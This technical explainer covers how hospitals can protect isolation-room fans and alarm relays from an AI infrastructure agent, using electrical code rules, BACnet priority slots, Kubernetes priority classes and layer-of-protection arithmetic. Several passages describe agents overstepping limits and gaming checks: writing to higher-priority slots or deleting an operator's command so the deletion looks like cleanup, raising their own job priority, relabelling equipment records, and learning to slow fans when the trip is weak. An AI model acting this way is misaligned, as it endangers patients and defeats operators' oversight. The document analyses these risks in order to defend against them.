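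Newer models often describe hazards plausibly but still classify the risk poorly. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 3,000 real hazard analyses from the car industry. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for risk classification, on a measure that gives every risk class equal weight. A major failing in the models' hazard descriptions was that they left out details of the situation that were critical to the danger. In the hospital, a similar answer would say that slowing fan 12 makes the air stuffy, without mentioning the patient.

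Models do better when everything they need is in the text. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, a 2026 paper that includes an automated form of STPA, measured the share of unsafe control actions that the software found as it made repeated passes over a document. The share rose quickly and then levelled off at around 92 percent for every model. The number of false findings kept growing, though further checks removed many of them. If a hospital's documents described 50 dependencies, software that found 92 percent would miss four, as well as any that nobody had written down. Vyas and colleagues add that people still need to review whatever software extracts from safety-critical drawings.

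#### Who should go first

Siddique worries most about how an AI's draft affects the people who read it. They tend to think in the draft's categories, and they doubt a hazard they have thought of themselves if the draft doesn't include it. They also spend most of their time, 60 to 70 percent by Siddique's estimate, checking what the AI found instead of looking for what it missed. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may then allow less time for the whole job. According to Siddique, these four effects multiply, so if each one alone left people with 80 percent of their ability to find new hazards, all four together would leave them with 41 percent.

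The argument is theoretical, and the 60 to 70 percent figure is an estimate. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't looking for hazards, but a similar effect is plausible when people check a confidently written document.

An easy remedy is for people and software to analyse the hospital without seeing each other's results, and for a lead analyst to then combine the lists. This keeps the draft from narrowing anyone's thinking and provides the two independent lists needed to estimate how many hazards neither includes. That estimate will be too low if the software's model learned hazard analysis from the same textbooks as the engineers, because both would tend to miss the same hazards.

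The software that searches for dependencies can also go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted tool for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include a report issued with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. In a hospital, that description would largely come from the equipment register. If the infrastructure agent can edit the register, it could relabel fan 12 while tidying the records, and the next analysis would treat the fan as ordinary ventilation. The agent should have read-only access to the register.

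## Priority classes that reserve power, air and computing

Once the hospital knows that exhaust fan 12 protects the people in the corridor, it has to keep the fan running when power is short. Hospitals usually do this with a priority class, a rank that determines which loads or tasks keep a resource when there is not enough for all. Priority classes are much older than AI. Electricians, ventilation engineers and programmers developed separate schemes, and a hospital with an infrastructure agent probably has all three.

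A rank is only useful if the agent can't change it, and schemes differ a lot in this.

| Strength | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate circuit | The agent has no means of switching the load's supply | Exit signs on their own emergency wiring |
| Locked rank | A device applies the rank, and the agent can send it commands but can't reprogram it | A switch that drops the laundry when the backup generator overloads |
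| Editable rank | Software stores the rank, and the agent may be able to rewrite it | A priority number attached to a computing job |

Under the same scheme, one agent may be able to edit a priority rank that another cannot, depending on the permissions of the account each agent uses. Stronger protections also take longer to correct. When a storeroom is turned into an isolation room, an electrician may need days to move a fan to another circuit, while changing a priority number takes seconds.

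### Power: emergency circuits

American hospitals follow some edition of the National Electrical Code, a model code that the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises every three years and that states adopt as law. HFM Magazine's *Understanding the NEC and its health care applications* describes the three groups of circuits, or branches, that a hospital's backup supply must power. NFPA's *Working Draft of Panel Meeting Output* (2024), which contains the hospital rules drafted for the 2026 edition, gives the time limit for restoring power to each branch after an outage.

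| Branch | Some of its loads | Return of power |
|---|---|---|
| Life safety | Exit signs, escape lighting, fire alarms | Within 10 seconds |
| Critical | Lighting and sockets for patient care, nurse call, clinical network equipment | Within 10 seconds |
| Equipment | Medical suction, smoke control, ventilation of isolation rooms | After the other two, in stages |

The branches divide at transfer switches, which detect when the normal supply fails and connect their circuits to the generator. A hospital can put other loads on the generator, but these need their own transfer switches, which must not connect a load that would overload the generator and must drop the load if an overload develops later. The priority order is locked because the switches respond to the electrical supply and not to an energy agent.

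Transfer switches respond to the loss of normal power, so they don't restrain an agent that tries to save electricity on a hot afternoon while the utility is still supplying plenty. A different article of the code covers that case.

#### Loads that an energy manager may not disconnect

EC&M's *Energy Management Systems and the NEC* (2014) illustrates why the rules exist with the example of a big motor that drives a building's fire pump, which supplies the sprinklers with water. The motor draws a huge current when it starts, which raises the electricity bill, and nobody needs it for normal work. The log shows that it hasn't run for three weeks, so locking it out looks like an easy way to save money.

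The 2014 edition of the National Electrical Code (NEC) introduced Article 750, on energy management systems. According to Hofkin's *Article 130 Energy Management Systems*, the 2026 edition took effect on 9 September 2025 and moved these rules to Article 130. EC&M's *Key Revisions to Chapter 1 of the 2026 NEC* explains that the new definition requires an energy management system to both monitor and control loads. An AI agent that runs a building's equipment seems to meet this definition.

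The prohibitions come in three lists.

| What the system may not do | Loads covered |
|---|---|
| Override the controls that keep a backup power source available | Fire pumps, health care facilities, emergency systems, legally required standby systems, critical operations power systems |
| Override the load-shedding controls that guarantee a minimum supply | The same, except health care facilities |
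| Disconnect the power | Lifts, escalators, moving walkways and stairlifts; ventilation that makes hazardous locations safer or removes hazardous gas; emergency lighting; essential electrical systems in health care facilities |

Legally required standby systems power loads such as smoke removal in some buildings, and critical operations power systems serve sites vital to public safety. The wording comes from NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 13 Meeting Output* (2024), in which the panel kept all three lists unchanged for the 2026 edition. The lists closely match those EC&M described ten years earlier.

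The last entry in the table is the most important for a hospital. Essential electrical systems include all three branches, so an energy manager is not allowed to disconnect the isolation room's ventilation if the hospital has wired it as the code expects. But the rule, read literally, doesn't prohibit an agent from slowing a fan to 80 percent, because the fan still has power.

Hospitals may also be following an older edition of the National Electrical Code. HFM Magazine notes that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, recognises a 2012 hospital code that refers to the 2011 edition, which predates Article 750. A state can still require a newer edition.

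#### Wiring that depends on the software

The 2026 edition adds rules for power control systems, which are energy management systems that also prevent wires from overloading. *The 411 on EMS and PCS* (Ode, 2026) explains that designers may rely on such a system when they calculate the load the wiring must carry, provided the system's setting is no more than 80 percent of the circuit breaker's rating. A building could then save copper by using wiring too small to run everything at once, but this would reduce the margin, and the software would have to hold back some loads whenever demand is high.

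Hofkin writes that a power control system that breaks down has to move to a predefined state that reduces the risk of an overload. That state protects the building from fire but could leave a fan switched off, so somebody needs to decide beforehand which loads stay on. Only qualified technicians may have access to the overload settings, and NFPA's draft accepts a password or a locked door to keep others out. The settings therefore work as a priority ranking the agent can't change, as long as nobody gives it the password.

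### Ventilation: sixteen slots for each command

BACnet is a standard that lets building equipment from different manufacturers exchange readings and commands. Several people and programs may set the speed of the same fan. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* lists a timetable, a facility manager and a service technician as examples. BACnet gives the fan's speed setting a priority array of sixteen numbered slots. Each command goes into one slot, and the fan runs at the value in the lowest-numbered slot that isn't empty.

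| Slot | Standard name | Who or what would typically write there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual Life Safety | A firefighter at a smoke-control panel |
| 2 | Automatic Life Safety | The fire alarm system |
| 5 | Critical Equipment Control | A routine that protects machinery, such as defrosting |
| 6 | Minimum On/Off | A timer that stops a motor from restarting too often |
| 8 | Manual Operator | A person using the building management system |
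| 16 | Lowest priority | A timetable or an energy agent |

Most of the remaining slots are free for the installer to assign. According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a command that doesn't specify a slot goes into slot 16. Manufacturers also assign slots in their own ways. One Beckhoff building product uses slot 1 for personal safety, slot 3 for plant safety and slot 15 for ordinary programs, and an engineer can change these numbers in a list of variables. Anyone connecting an agent to an existing building therefore has to look up what the slots mean there.

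The current edition, ANSI/ASHRAE 135-2024, appeared in December 2024. ASHRAE SSPC 135, the committee that maintains the standard, announced it in *ANSI/ASHRAE 135-2024 Now Published* (2024), which doesn't list the priority array among the main changes.

#### When a higher command is released

To release a command, the sender writes NULL, meaning "empty", into its slot. The fan then follows the value in the next occupied slot, which may have been there unnoticed. Suppose the fire alarm system commands fan 12 to run at full speed to clear smoke, and the agent starts its power cut ten minutes later.

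| Time | Event | Slot 2 | Slot 16 | Fan speed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The fire alarm system writes 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 14:10 | The agent writes 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 14:20 | The agent sees no saving and writes 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 14:30 | The fire alarm system writes NULL | empty | 50 | 50 |

At 14:30 the fan drops to half speed although nobody has sent it a new speed. A check at 14:20 would have found nothing wrong. Control engineers call a similar problem "windup", in which a controller whose commands have no effect keeps increasing its correction, and the whole accumulated correction is applied at once when the obstacle goes away. An adaptive optimiser is prone to this if its commands are evaluated only by the power they save. The remedy is to let the agent read which slot is in force and make it stop adjusting the fan while a higher-priority command is active.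 The operator can also clear slot 16 before releasing the higher-priority command.

If all sixteen slots are empty, the fan runs at a stored default. A default of zero suits an office fan but would be dangerous in an isolation room.

The hospital could protect fan 12 by writing 100 percent into slot 5 and leaving it there. The agent's commands in slot 16 would then have no effect. The default should also be 100 percent, because some controllers lose the contents of their slots when they restart. However, the fan couldn't slow down when the room is empty, and the agent could still speed up the supply fan until the leak reverses. A slot holds a single value, so it can't require the exhaust to exceed the supply. For that, the hospital needs a program that compares the two flows and writes into a high-priority slot when they get too close.

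### Computing: priority numbers and reservations

Many organisations run their programs on a cluster of servers managed by Kubernetes, open-source software that decides which server each program runs on. Its priority classes have been a stable feature since 2019. Each class has a name and a number, which users can set as high as one billion. Kubernetes reserves larger numbers for programs that the cluster itself needs. A program without an assigned class gets priority zero, unless the administrator has chosen another default.

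The number matters when the cluster is full. Suppose the alarm relay has priority 1,000 and needs a new server because its old one has failed:

1. Kubernetes finds no server with enough room.
2. It looks for a server where stopping programs with a lower priority would make room.
3. It tells those programs to shut down, normally allowing them 30 seconds.
4. It starts the relay in the space they leave.

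This is called preemption. It works only against programs with a lower priority, so if a relay and a report-generating job both have priority zero, the relay has to wait for room. Even when preemption works, the relay is down for half a minute or more. A hospital that can't accept that gap needs two copies of the relay on different servers.

A program can also reserve processor time and memory, which Kubernetes counts as occupied even when the program is idle. Reservations can matter more than priority. When a server runs short of memory, Kubernetes first stops programs that are using more than they reserved, starting with the lowest priority among them. A high-priority relay with no reservation can therefore be stopped before a low-priority job that has stayed within its reservation. The relay's reservation should be large enough for a major emergency, and an agent that trims reservations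 to match recent use, as Google's quota rightsizer did, should not have permission to change it.

Neither feature protects the relay from a direct order to stop. An agent whose account may delete programs can delete the relay whatever its priority, because priority only determines which programs get space when there isn't enough for all of them. Kubernetes controls deletion through a separate system of permissions, so the hospital has to set both priorities and permissions correctly.

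### The hospital on a hot afternoon

The hospital has to cut its power draw from 1,150 kW to 1,000 kW. Suppose it complies with the electrical code, but nobody has assigned a priority to the isolation-room fan in BACnet or the alarm relay in Kubernetes.

| | Life-safety loads (50 kW) | Isolation-room fans (20 kW) | Alarm relay (1 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Life safety branch | Equipment branch | Critical branch |
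| Ventilation | No shared fan speeds | Nothing above the agent's slot 16 | Nothing above slot 16 for the room's cooling |
| Computing | Not on the shared servers | Not on the shared servers | No class, so priority zero |
| Result | Stay on | The agent sets their speed | The agent can leave the relay waiting |

The labelled 50 kW stays powered because the agent can neither disconnect it nor turn it down. The other two functions still fail, even though their electricity supply is protected. Fan 12 is connected and turning, but at a speed the agent chose. If the agent saves power by moving work off servers and switching them off, the relay may end up in a queue, even though its original server would still have had power from a circuit designed for patient care if it had been left on.

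A device's priority for electrical power does not set the priority of the commands sent to it, and different people usually manage the two. The electrician who put the fan on the equipment branch knew that it served an isolation room. That information went into a drawing and onto a circuit label but never into the BACnet controller.

In a building without such circuits, the two functions would be at even greater risk. If staff have turned a storeroom into an isolation room during an outbreak, its fan may well be on an ordinary circuit.

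### Five ways that ranking fails

#### Nobody ranked the load

Kubernetes assigns priority zero to a program without a class, and BACnet puts a command without a slot number in slot 16. Both schemes leave anything unranked at the bottom. These defaults are reasonable for a schedule or a test program, but wrong for a safety function that nobody has identified as one. The Texas gas facilities missing from the list of critical loads were also given low priority by default.

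Johnston (2014), in *Managing Energy Management*, expects the person who carries out the energy audit to know which loads are off limits, such as fans that keep smoke out of escape stairs, lighting along escape routes, and ventilation that makes a hazardous area less hazardous. An experienced auditor would probably recognise all of these but may know nothing about infection control, so the nurse and the network engineer who took part in the hazard analysis must also help with the ranking.

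An adaptive optimiser looks for savings among the loads that nobody has ranked, so it makes harm from the omission more likely, although it doesn't cause the omission itself. The hospital can repeat the hazard analysis, and it can also change the default so that unclassified programs rank above those that somebody has deliberately marked as interruptible.

#### Too much is critical

Suppose every department asks for the top rank and gets it, until 1,040 of the hospital's 1,150 kW counts as critical. If the agent cuts the remaining 110 kW completely, it is still 40 kW short. It has to take the 40 kW from critical loads, but it can't use rank to choose among them, because the isolation room and the director's air conditioning have the same rank. Kubernetes has the same problem, because programs of equal priority can't displace each other.

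Those who assign priorities have an incentive to rank too high. NFPA's draft hospital rules sort equipment into four categories by how badly its failure could hurt somebody. The hospital has to document a risk assessment for its choice, unless it chooses the top category. This exemption is a sensible way to encourage caution, but it means the highest rank needs the least explanation. The top category's stricter requirements do cost the hospital money, whereas a computing department that can enter any priority number it likes doesn't have even that expense to consider.

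An agent would probably speed this up, because it tends to cut the same low-priority loads every hot afternoon, and after a few weeks the people who depend on those loads will ask for a higher rank.

The electrical code allows only the loads it names on the life safety branch, according to HFM Magazine. It also requires a backup supply large enough for the likely maximum demand of all the essential loads, so a hospital that adds many loads has to buy a bigger generator. The other two schemes need an artificial limit. A Kubernetes administrator can set a quota for each priority class, and a building manager can require everything in the top rank to fit within the supply that would remain in the worst credible shortage.

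#### The protected load depends on an unprotected one

Suppose the relay now has the highest priority in the cluster, a generous reservation and a server on the critical branch. It still needs cooling. The hospital's servers give off 400 kW of heat, and if they stand in a room of 1,000 cubic metres, the air takes about 1.2 megajoules to warm by one degree. With no cooling at all, 400 kW would warm the air by

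400 kW ÷ 1,200 kJ per °C ≈ 0.33 °C a second,

or 20 °C a minute. The racks, floor and walls absorb a lot of the heat, so the real rise would be slower, but the servers would probably start shutting themselves down within minutes. A network switch that loses power would silence the relay even sooner.

An adaptive optimiser makes this failure much more likely. If the relay and its server are off limits, the agent will look for savings in the cooling next, even though it doesn't intend to harm the relay. It could also lower the power limit on the processors. The relay would then keep its reserved share of a processor, but the processor would be too slow to handle a burst of alarms.

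The remedy is to rank every supply at least as high as the most important thing that depends on it. The electrical code already does this for generators. Under NFPA's draft, the fuel pumps, fans, louvres and controls that a generator needs must be on the life safety branch or connected directly to the generator's output. Otherwise, cutting power to a low-ranked fuel pump could stop the generator that supplies every high-ranked load. The code does less for data rooms. NFPA's draft removes their cooling from the loads listed for the equipment branch, although a hospital may still choose to put it there. Even then, the branch only keeps the cooling connected, and the hospital still has to set a minimum in BACnet.

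Someone has to trace the dependencies first, which can form a loop. If the cooling plant's controller runs on a server in the room it cools, the server and the plant depend on each other, and both belong in the top rank. After a failure, someone may have to use a manual switch to restart them.

#### Unimportant work holds what important work needs

Before the relay can forward an alarm, it has to look up the nurse on duty in the staff database. A backup program locks that database for a few seconds each time it copies a section, and the relay has to wait. This is normally harmless. But the backup has a low priority, so the agent pauses it in the middle of a copy to save power, and the lock stays in place. The relay, the most important program in the hospital, is now waiting for a backup that can't finish because the agent has paused it.

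Programmers call this priority inversion. The best-known case happened on Mars in 1997, when NASA's Pathfinder lander kept resetting. A low-priority program that handled weather data held a lock that a high-priority program needed, and medium-priority programs kept interrupting the weather program before it could release the lock. A timer detected that the high-priority work was late and restarted the computer. Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth and sent the lander a correction that turned on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a program holding a lock the priority of the most important program waiting for that lock, so it can finish quickly and release it.

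Priority inheritance works within one computer's operating system. Kubernetes has no general equivalent for database locks, because it has no information about which program is waiting for which. The hospital could give the relay its own copy of the duty list, or have the database cancel any lock if the program holding it has sent nothing for a few seconds. It could also require the agent to signal a program to reach a safe stopping point before pausing it.

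An optimiser makes priority inversion more likely because it pauses more work more often. Pausing the backup saves the same amount whether or not the backup holds a lock, so the optimiser gains nothing by targeting the lock.

#### The agent can write at a higher rank

Suppose an operator has fixed fan 12 at full speed in slot 8. A language-model agent writes 80 percent into slot 16, sees no change in speed, and reads the other slots to find out why. If its account allows, it can then override the operator by writing 80 percent into slot 7, or delete the operator's command by writing NULL into slot 8. The deletion may look like routine cleanup in the log. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* confirms that users of its system can set or release any level their privileges cover. In Kubernetes, an agent with an administrator's account could give its own jobs a higher priority than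 the relay's, or delete the relay's priority class, which would prevent the next copy of the relay that needs that class from starting.

A cooling controller that can only set temperatures and fan speeds can't choose its own priority class. A language-model agent with general tools can, and adaptive optimisers find this kind of workaround when a low rank keeps them from a better score. The agent can do this without ill intent, because system administrators routinely change settings that block a task.

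The agent should have its own account with permission to write only to slot 16. The device or a gateway in front of it has to enforce this limit, because an instruction in the agent's prompt would not be enough. Enforcement used to be difficult in BACnet because older controllers generally accept a command at any priority from any device that can reach them. The 2024 edition added authentication and authorisation. ASHRAE's *135-2020 Addendum CP Errata Summary* (2025) describes a mechanism that requires a device to prove its identity and be authorised before it can carry out a protected operation on another device. Building controllers often stay in service for decades, so for many years a gateway that discards the agent's writes to slots 1 to 15 will be more practical.

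For critical operations power systems, the October version of NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 13 Meeting Output* (2024) lets the owner either restrict control to a local connection that isn't on any network, or keep the network connection and have the system evaluated or assessed for cybersecurity. Such an assessment mostly looks for ways an outsider could get in, but an infrastructure agent already has a valid password. The local connection is therefore a much better option against an agent, although an engineer has to walk to the cabinet whenever a setting needs to change.

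## Independent safety layers and the arithmetic behind them

A priority class can keep power flowing to the isolation room's exhaust fan, but air can still start leaking out of the room if an infrastructure agent slows the fan or a belt breaks. The hospital therefore needs a protection that acts when ordinary control fails. Engineers have a standard way to calculate how often several such protections will fail together, but it works much better for random failures, such as broken belts, than for failures caused by an adaptive optimiser.

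### What makes a layer independent

An independent safety layer has its own sensor, logic, actuator, power supply and access rights. Engineers call a layer that acts automatically at a fixed limit a "trip". Suppose the hospital installs one on the isolation room. A sensor measures the difference in pressure between the room and the corridor. As long as the room's pressure is lower, a relay supplies the current that holds open a damper in the supply duct. If the difference disappears, the relay cuts the current and a spring closes the damper. With the supply shut off and the exhaust still running, air leaks in from the corridor again.

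| Part | What could happen if the trip shared it with the ordinary controls |
|---|---|
| Sensor | A sensor stuck at a healthy reading misleads both |
| Logic | A crash in the building management system stops both |
| Actuator | A trip that works by speeding up the exhaust fan can't help when that fan has seized |
| Power supply | One blown fuse stops the fan, along with any trip that needs electricity to act |
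| Access rights | An agent that may change fan speeds may also change the trip's limit |

Access rights matter most when the controller is an agent. A shared sensor causes trouble only if it breaks, which may take decades, but an agent with a shared account can disable the trip at any time. The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, addresses this risk. Where one system does both safety work and other work, the standard defines adequate independence to mean that neither a fault in the other functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function (IEC, 2003).

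Independent layers differ in how they decide when to act.

| Kind of layer | How it decides | Isolation-room example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instrumented system | Usually with a programmable controller built for safety work | The controller reads three pressure sensors and closes the supply damper if two of them show a loss of pressure difference | Anyone who can reach the program can change it |
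| Hardwired interlock | The wiring is the logic | The current that holds the supply damper open runs through an airflow switch in the exhaust duct | It can apply only a simple rule, and a short piece of wire can bypass it |
| Mechanical device | It responds directly to a force, or just blocks a movement | A bolt stops the exhaust damper from closing too far | It can rust or stick |

The designers also have to choose the safe state, which is the condition the layer should bring about. For a boiler, the safe state is "off". The alarm relay has no such state, because switching it off is the danger, so an independent layer would have to detect when the relay stops transmitting. For example, the relay could signal the nurses' phones every 30 seconds, and any phone that missed two signals in a row would sound a warning. The phones run on their own batteries, so an agent that manages servers couldn't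 cut their power.

### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of the standard, applies to refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. It doesn't cover hospitals or data centres, but its rules are the clearest available on how far to trust an ordinary controller.

If the company hasn't built the ordinary controller to the standard, the safety instrumented system must be separate and independent enough that the controller can't compromise it. The two may exchange operating data, and they may share a device if the company can show that a failure of the ordinary controller would not compromise the safety function.

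A company may also count the ordinary controller as a protection if, for example, it automatically lowers a burner's flame when something goes wrong. IEC limits the credit for this to a tenfold reduction in risk. On the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast, Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, explains that the standard also allows an ordinary control system to appear at most twice in one accident scenario, whether as a cause or as a protection. He gives the example of a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through tubes, which can overheat and burst if the flow drops. The same control system regulates the flow, raises an alarm when the tubes get hot, and can turn the flame down to a minimum. If a fault in the flow control starts the trouble, the system has already appeared once, as the cause, so the company may take credit for the alarm or the low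 flame, but not both.

According to Marszal's calculations, two protections that share only a central processor can together reduce risk a hundredfold, but not a thousandfold. A backup processor doesn't change this, because it takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main one. An undetected fault still stops both protections.

An infrastructure agent works through the building management system, so under these rules a bad command from the agent would count as a failure of the ordinary controller. Suppose the hospital uses that system to set a minimum fan speed and to show an alarm on the operator's screen. At most one of these would count as an independent layer, with credit for a tenfold reduction. If the agent's account can edit both, the hospital shouldn't count either.

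Manufacturers also sell equipment that runs control and safety programs on the same processor. The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, notes that software tools can help keep the programs apart, but that demonstrating they are independent is harder. An agent that can write and load its own programs would make this harder still.

### Probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a layer does not work when an event requires it to. Suppose a trip breaks silently λ times a year on average, and a technician tests it every *T* years. A fault can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average chance that a demand finds the trip broken is therefore

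PFD ≈ λ*T* ÷ 2.

If the hospital's pressure trip fails on average once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 per year) and a technician tests it every year, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. Testing it every two years would double the PFD to 0.02.

IEC groups the functions of safety instrumented systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Reduction in risk |
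|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A PFD of exactly 0.01 belongs to SIL 1, so the pressure trip just misses SIL 2. Few sites should need SIL 4. If a company calculates that it needs to reduce risk by a factor of more than 10,000, the standard requires it to look first for a way to make the process itself less dangerous.

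The PFD of a layer has to account for everything that could stop it from working, including people's mistakes. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the example of relief valves. Several companies found that the PFD of the relief valve itself was between 0.001 and 0.02. But many relief valves have a hand valve in the same pipe, so that technicians can isolate them for maintenance. The chance that somebody had left this hand valve closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even with a tag on it to show that it should stay open. A committee of experts therefore recommended a PFD of 0.1 for such an arrangement until the site can prove that it does better. A better relief valve would have helped these companies very little, because the hand valve could still have been left closed.

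### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) combines these figures into an estimate of how often an accident will happen. Chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and Bridges and Dowell were among its originators. The analyst works through one scenario at a time:

1. Take a cause and a consequence from the hazard analysis.
2. Estimate how often the cause, called the initiating event, will happen.
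3. List the layers that could each prevent the consequence alone.
4. Check that they are independent of the initiating event and of each other.
5. Multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the PFD of every layer.
6. Compare the result with a target, and add or improve a layer if it is too high.

In symbols, with *f*₀ for the frequency of the initiating event, the accident frequency is

*f* = *f*₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

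For the isolation room, the initiating event is that the ordinary controls, including the agent, let the leak reverse. Under the first edition of the IEC standard, the analyst cannot assume that an ordinary controller has a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours. That is about 0.09 a year, which the analyst rounds to 0.1.

The pressure trip has a PFD of 0.01. Suppose the hospital also puts a battery-powered alarm outside the room, with its own sensor. If the trip fails, the alarm sounds, and a nurse clears the corridor and calls an engineer. People miss alarms or misunderstand them, so the analyst gives this layer a PFD of 0.1. Infectious air then reaches people in the corridor

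0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. If the hospital's target is once in 1,000 years, it can stop there. A target of once in 100,000 years would require another layer with a PFD of 0.1.

Bridges and colleagues, who originated the method, describe such results as correct only to an order of magnitude, and only if the analyst follows the rules. They complain that many users take a probability of failure on demand from a published list without checking that their own equipment achieves it. Some users also "cook" a disappointing answer with extra factors, such as the chance that nobody is nearby. In catastrophes, it has normally proved wrong to put the chance that somebody is present below 1, because people come to fix the problem.

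### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the PFDs is correct only if the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure, a single event that disables several layers, violates this assumption. Suppose the hospital buys a second pressure trip, identical to the first. The product for the pair is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But if a tenth of all trip failures have a cause that affects both, such as dust in the corridor or a bad batch of relays, the chance of losing both is at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The second trip then reduces the chance of failure about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold suggested by the product.

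The common cause can be routine work that looks harmless. A technician who calibrates both sensors with the same faulty gauge disables both. IEC also warns about testing them on the same day, because both trips then go longest without a test at the same time. For two trips tested together, the average chance that both are broken at once is a third higher than the product of their PFDs, even if they share no causes of failure.

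Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same people. Bridges and colleagues count each work group only once in a scenario, so a second alarm that relies on the same ward's nurses would add nothing to the calculation. They say that LOPA is the wrong method if the layers depend on each other, and that the analyst then needs a fault tree or a similar technique that can represent what the layers share.

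An infrastructure agent is an unusual common cause because it can affect so many layers through one account. Suppose the hospital saves money by sending the corridor alarm to the nurses' phones through the alarm relay. To shed 150 kW on a hot afternoon, the agent both slows the exhaust fan and pauses the relay. The alarm's PFD is then 1, and the accident frequency rises to 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001 a year. An analyst who read the maintenance records for the fan and the relay would have had no reason to expect them to fail together.

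### How an adaptive optimiser breaks the sum

Even with a separate alarm, an optimiser can make the result wrong by changing the conditions under which the layers have to work.

| Case | Demands a year | Trip's PFD | Alarm's PFD | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 (once in 10,000 years) |
| The agent runs closer to the limit | 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 (once in 500 years) |
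| Demands come when the trip is weak | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 (once in 500 years) |
| Both | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 (once in 25 years) |

#### More demands

The room's exhaust normally removes 100 cubic metres of air an hour more than the supply brings in, and the analyst assumed that a dip big enough to reverse the leak would happen once in ten years. An agent that has learned to hold this surplus at 20 saves power all year, but a dip of only 20 can then reverse the leak, and a gust of wind at the outlet or a dirty filter could cause one. If this happens twice a year, the trip is needed twenty times as often. The demand rate multiplied by the trip's probability of failure is also twenty times as high, although the trip is as reliable as before.

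The trip is also operating outside the conditions its PFD was meant for. IEC classes a function as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year. It provides a second scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour, for functions that work continuously, and permits its use for trips that act more than once a year. This is because frequent demands will probably expose a hidden fault before the yearly test does. With 100 demands a year, a broken trip would face one within days. The accident rate would then depend almost entirely on how often the trip breaks, and frequent testing would hardly reduce it.

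At two demands a year, the product is too pessimistic, because the same fault can't do harm twice if somebody notices and repairs the trip each time it fails to act. With these repairs, the rise is about twelvefold instead of twentyfold. But other effects increase the risk, since nurses who hear the corridor alarm often will take it less seriously, and engineers may come to treat the trip as a normal part of the ventilation.

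Something similar happened among people at the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in December 2005. According to the official investigation, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the tank had a gauge with three alarms and an independent switch meant to stop the filling if the gauge failed. The depot was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, and storage space was tight. Supervisors relied on the gauge's alarms to control the filling, and occasionally let the level rise past the highest one. This routine use of the alarms left the switch as the only protection.

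That gauge stuck 14 times in a little over three months, or about 50 times a year. The switch wasn't working either, because the installers had left off the padlock that was needed to hold its test lever in the right position. They thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering. On the night of the accident the gauge stuck again, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and exploded. Over 40 people were injured, and nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday. The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff had depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch often wasn't working.

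A hospital can detect a rise in demands by counting them and comparing the count with the rate the designers assumed, which IEC requires them to write down. If demands come at random at an average of 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more in one year is about 0.5 percent. Two demands within a year are therefore good evidence that the assumed rate is wrong, and a good reason to take the agent off the ventilation until somebody finds the cause.

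This requires people to record events in which nothing bad happened. Bridges and colleagues think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses per accident, counting each time they find a layer broken, but companies actually report about two.

#### Demands at the wrong time

A PFD is an average over time, so a trip can meet its stated PFD and still be much less reliable on some days. Suppose the trip's sensor is in a plant room that gets very hot in summer, and the sensor tends to stick at its last reading when it overheats. On the hottest 5 percent of days, the trip has a one-in-five chance of failing, and on all other days it works perfectly. Its average PFD is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, as stated, and a technician who tests it every April will find nothing wrong.

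A worn belt can break on any day, so 0.01 is the right PFD for the trip in that case. But the agent slows the fans on the hottest afternoons, when the hospital has to shed load. Every demand then comes on a day when the trip's PFD is 0.2, so accidents are 20 times as frequent as calculated, even though the number of demands hasn't increased.

Bridges and colleagues describe an older version of this mistake. An electric heater keeps a water pipe in Houston from freezing, and it loses power once a year. Houston has freezing weather for about one week in 52, so an analyst might multiply one power failure a year by 0.02 and expect a frozen pipe once in 50 years. But freezing weather causes some of the power failures, as it did in Texas in February 2021. If it caused half of them, the pipe would freeze once in two years.

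An optimiser may make the timing worse than the weather alone would. Each time the trip works, it closes the damper and somebody resets the fans to full speed, so the agent loses a saving it would have kept if the trip had failed. Retraining the agent on these records therefore rewards it for slowing the fan on days when the trip doesn't respond. If the agent's data include the plant room's temperature, it could learn this pattern without any data on the trip itself. The best remedy is to test the trip when the agent is most likely to cause a demand, which for this hospital is on a hot afternoon in July.

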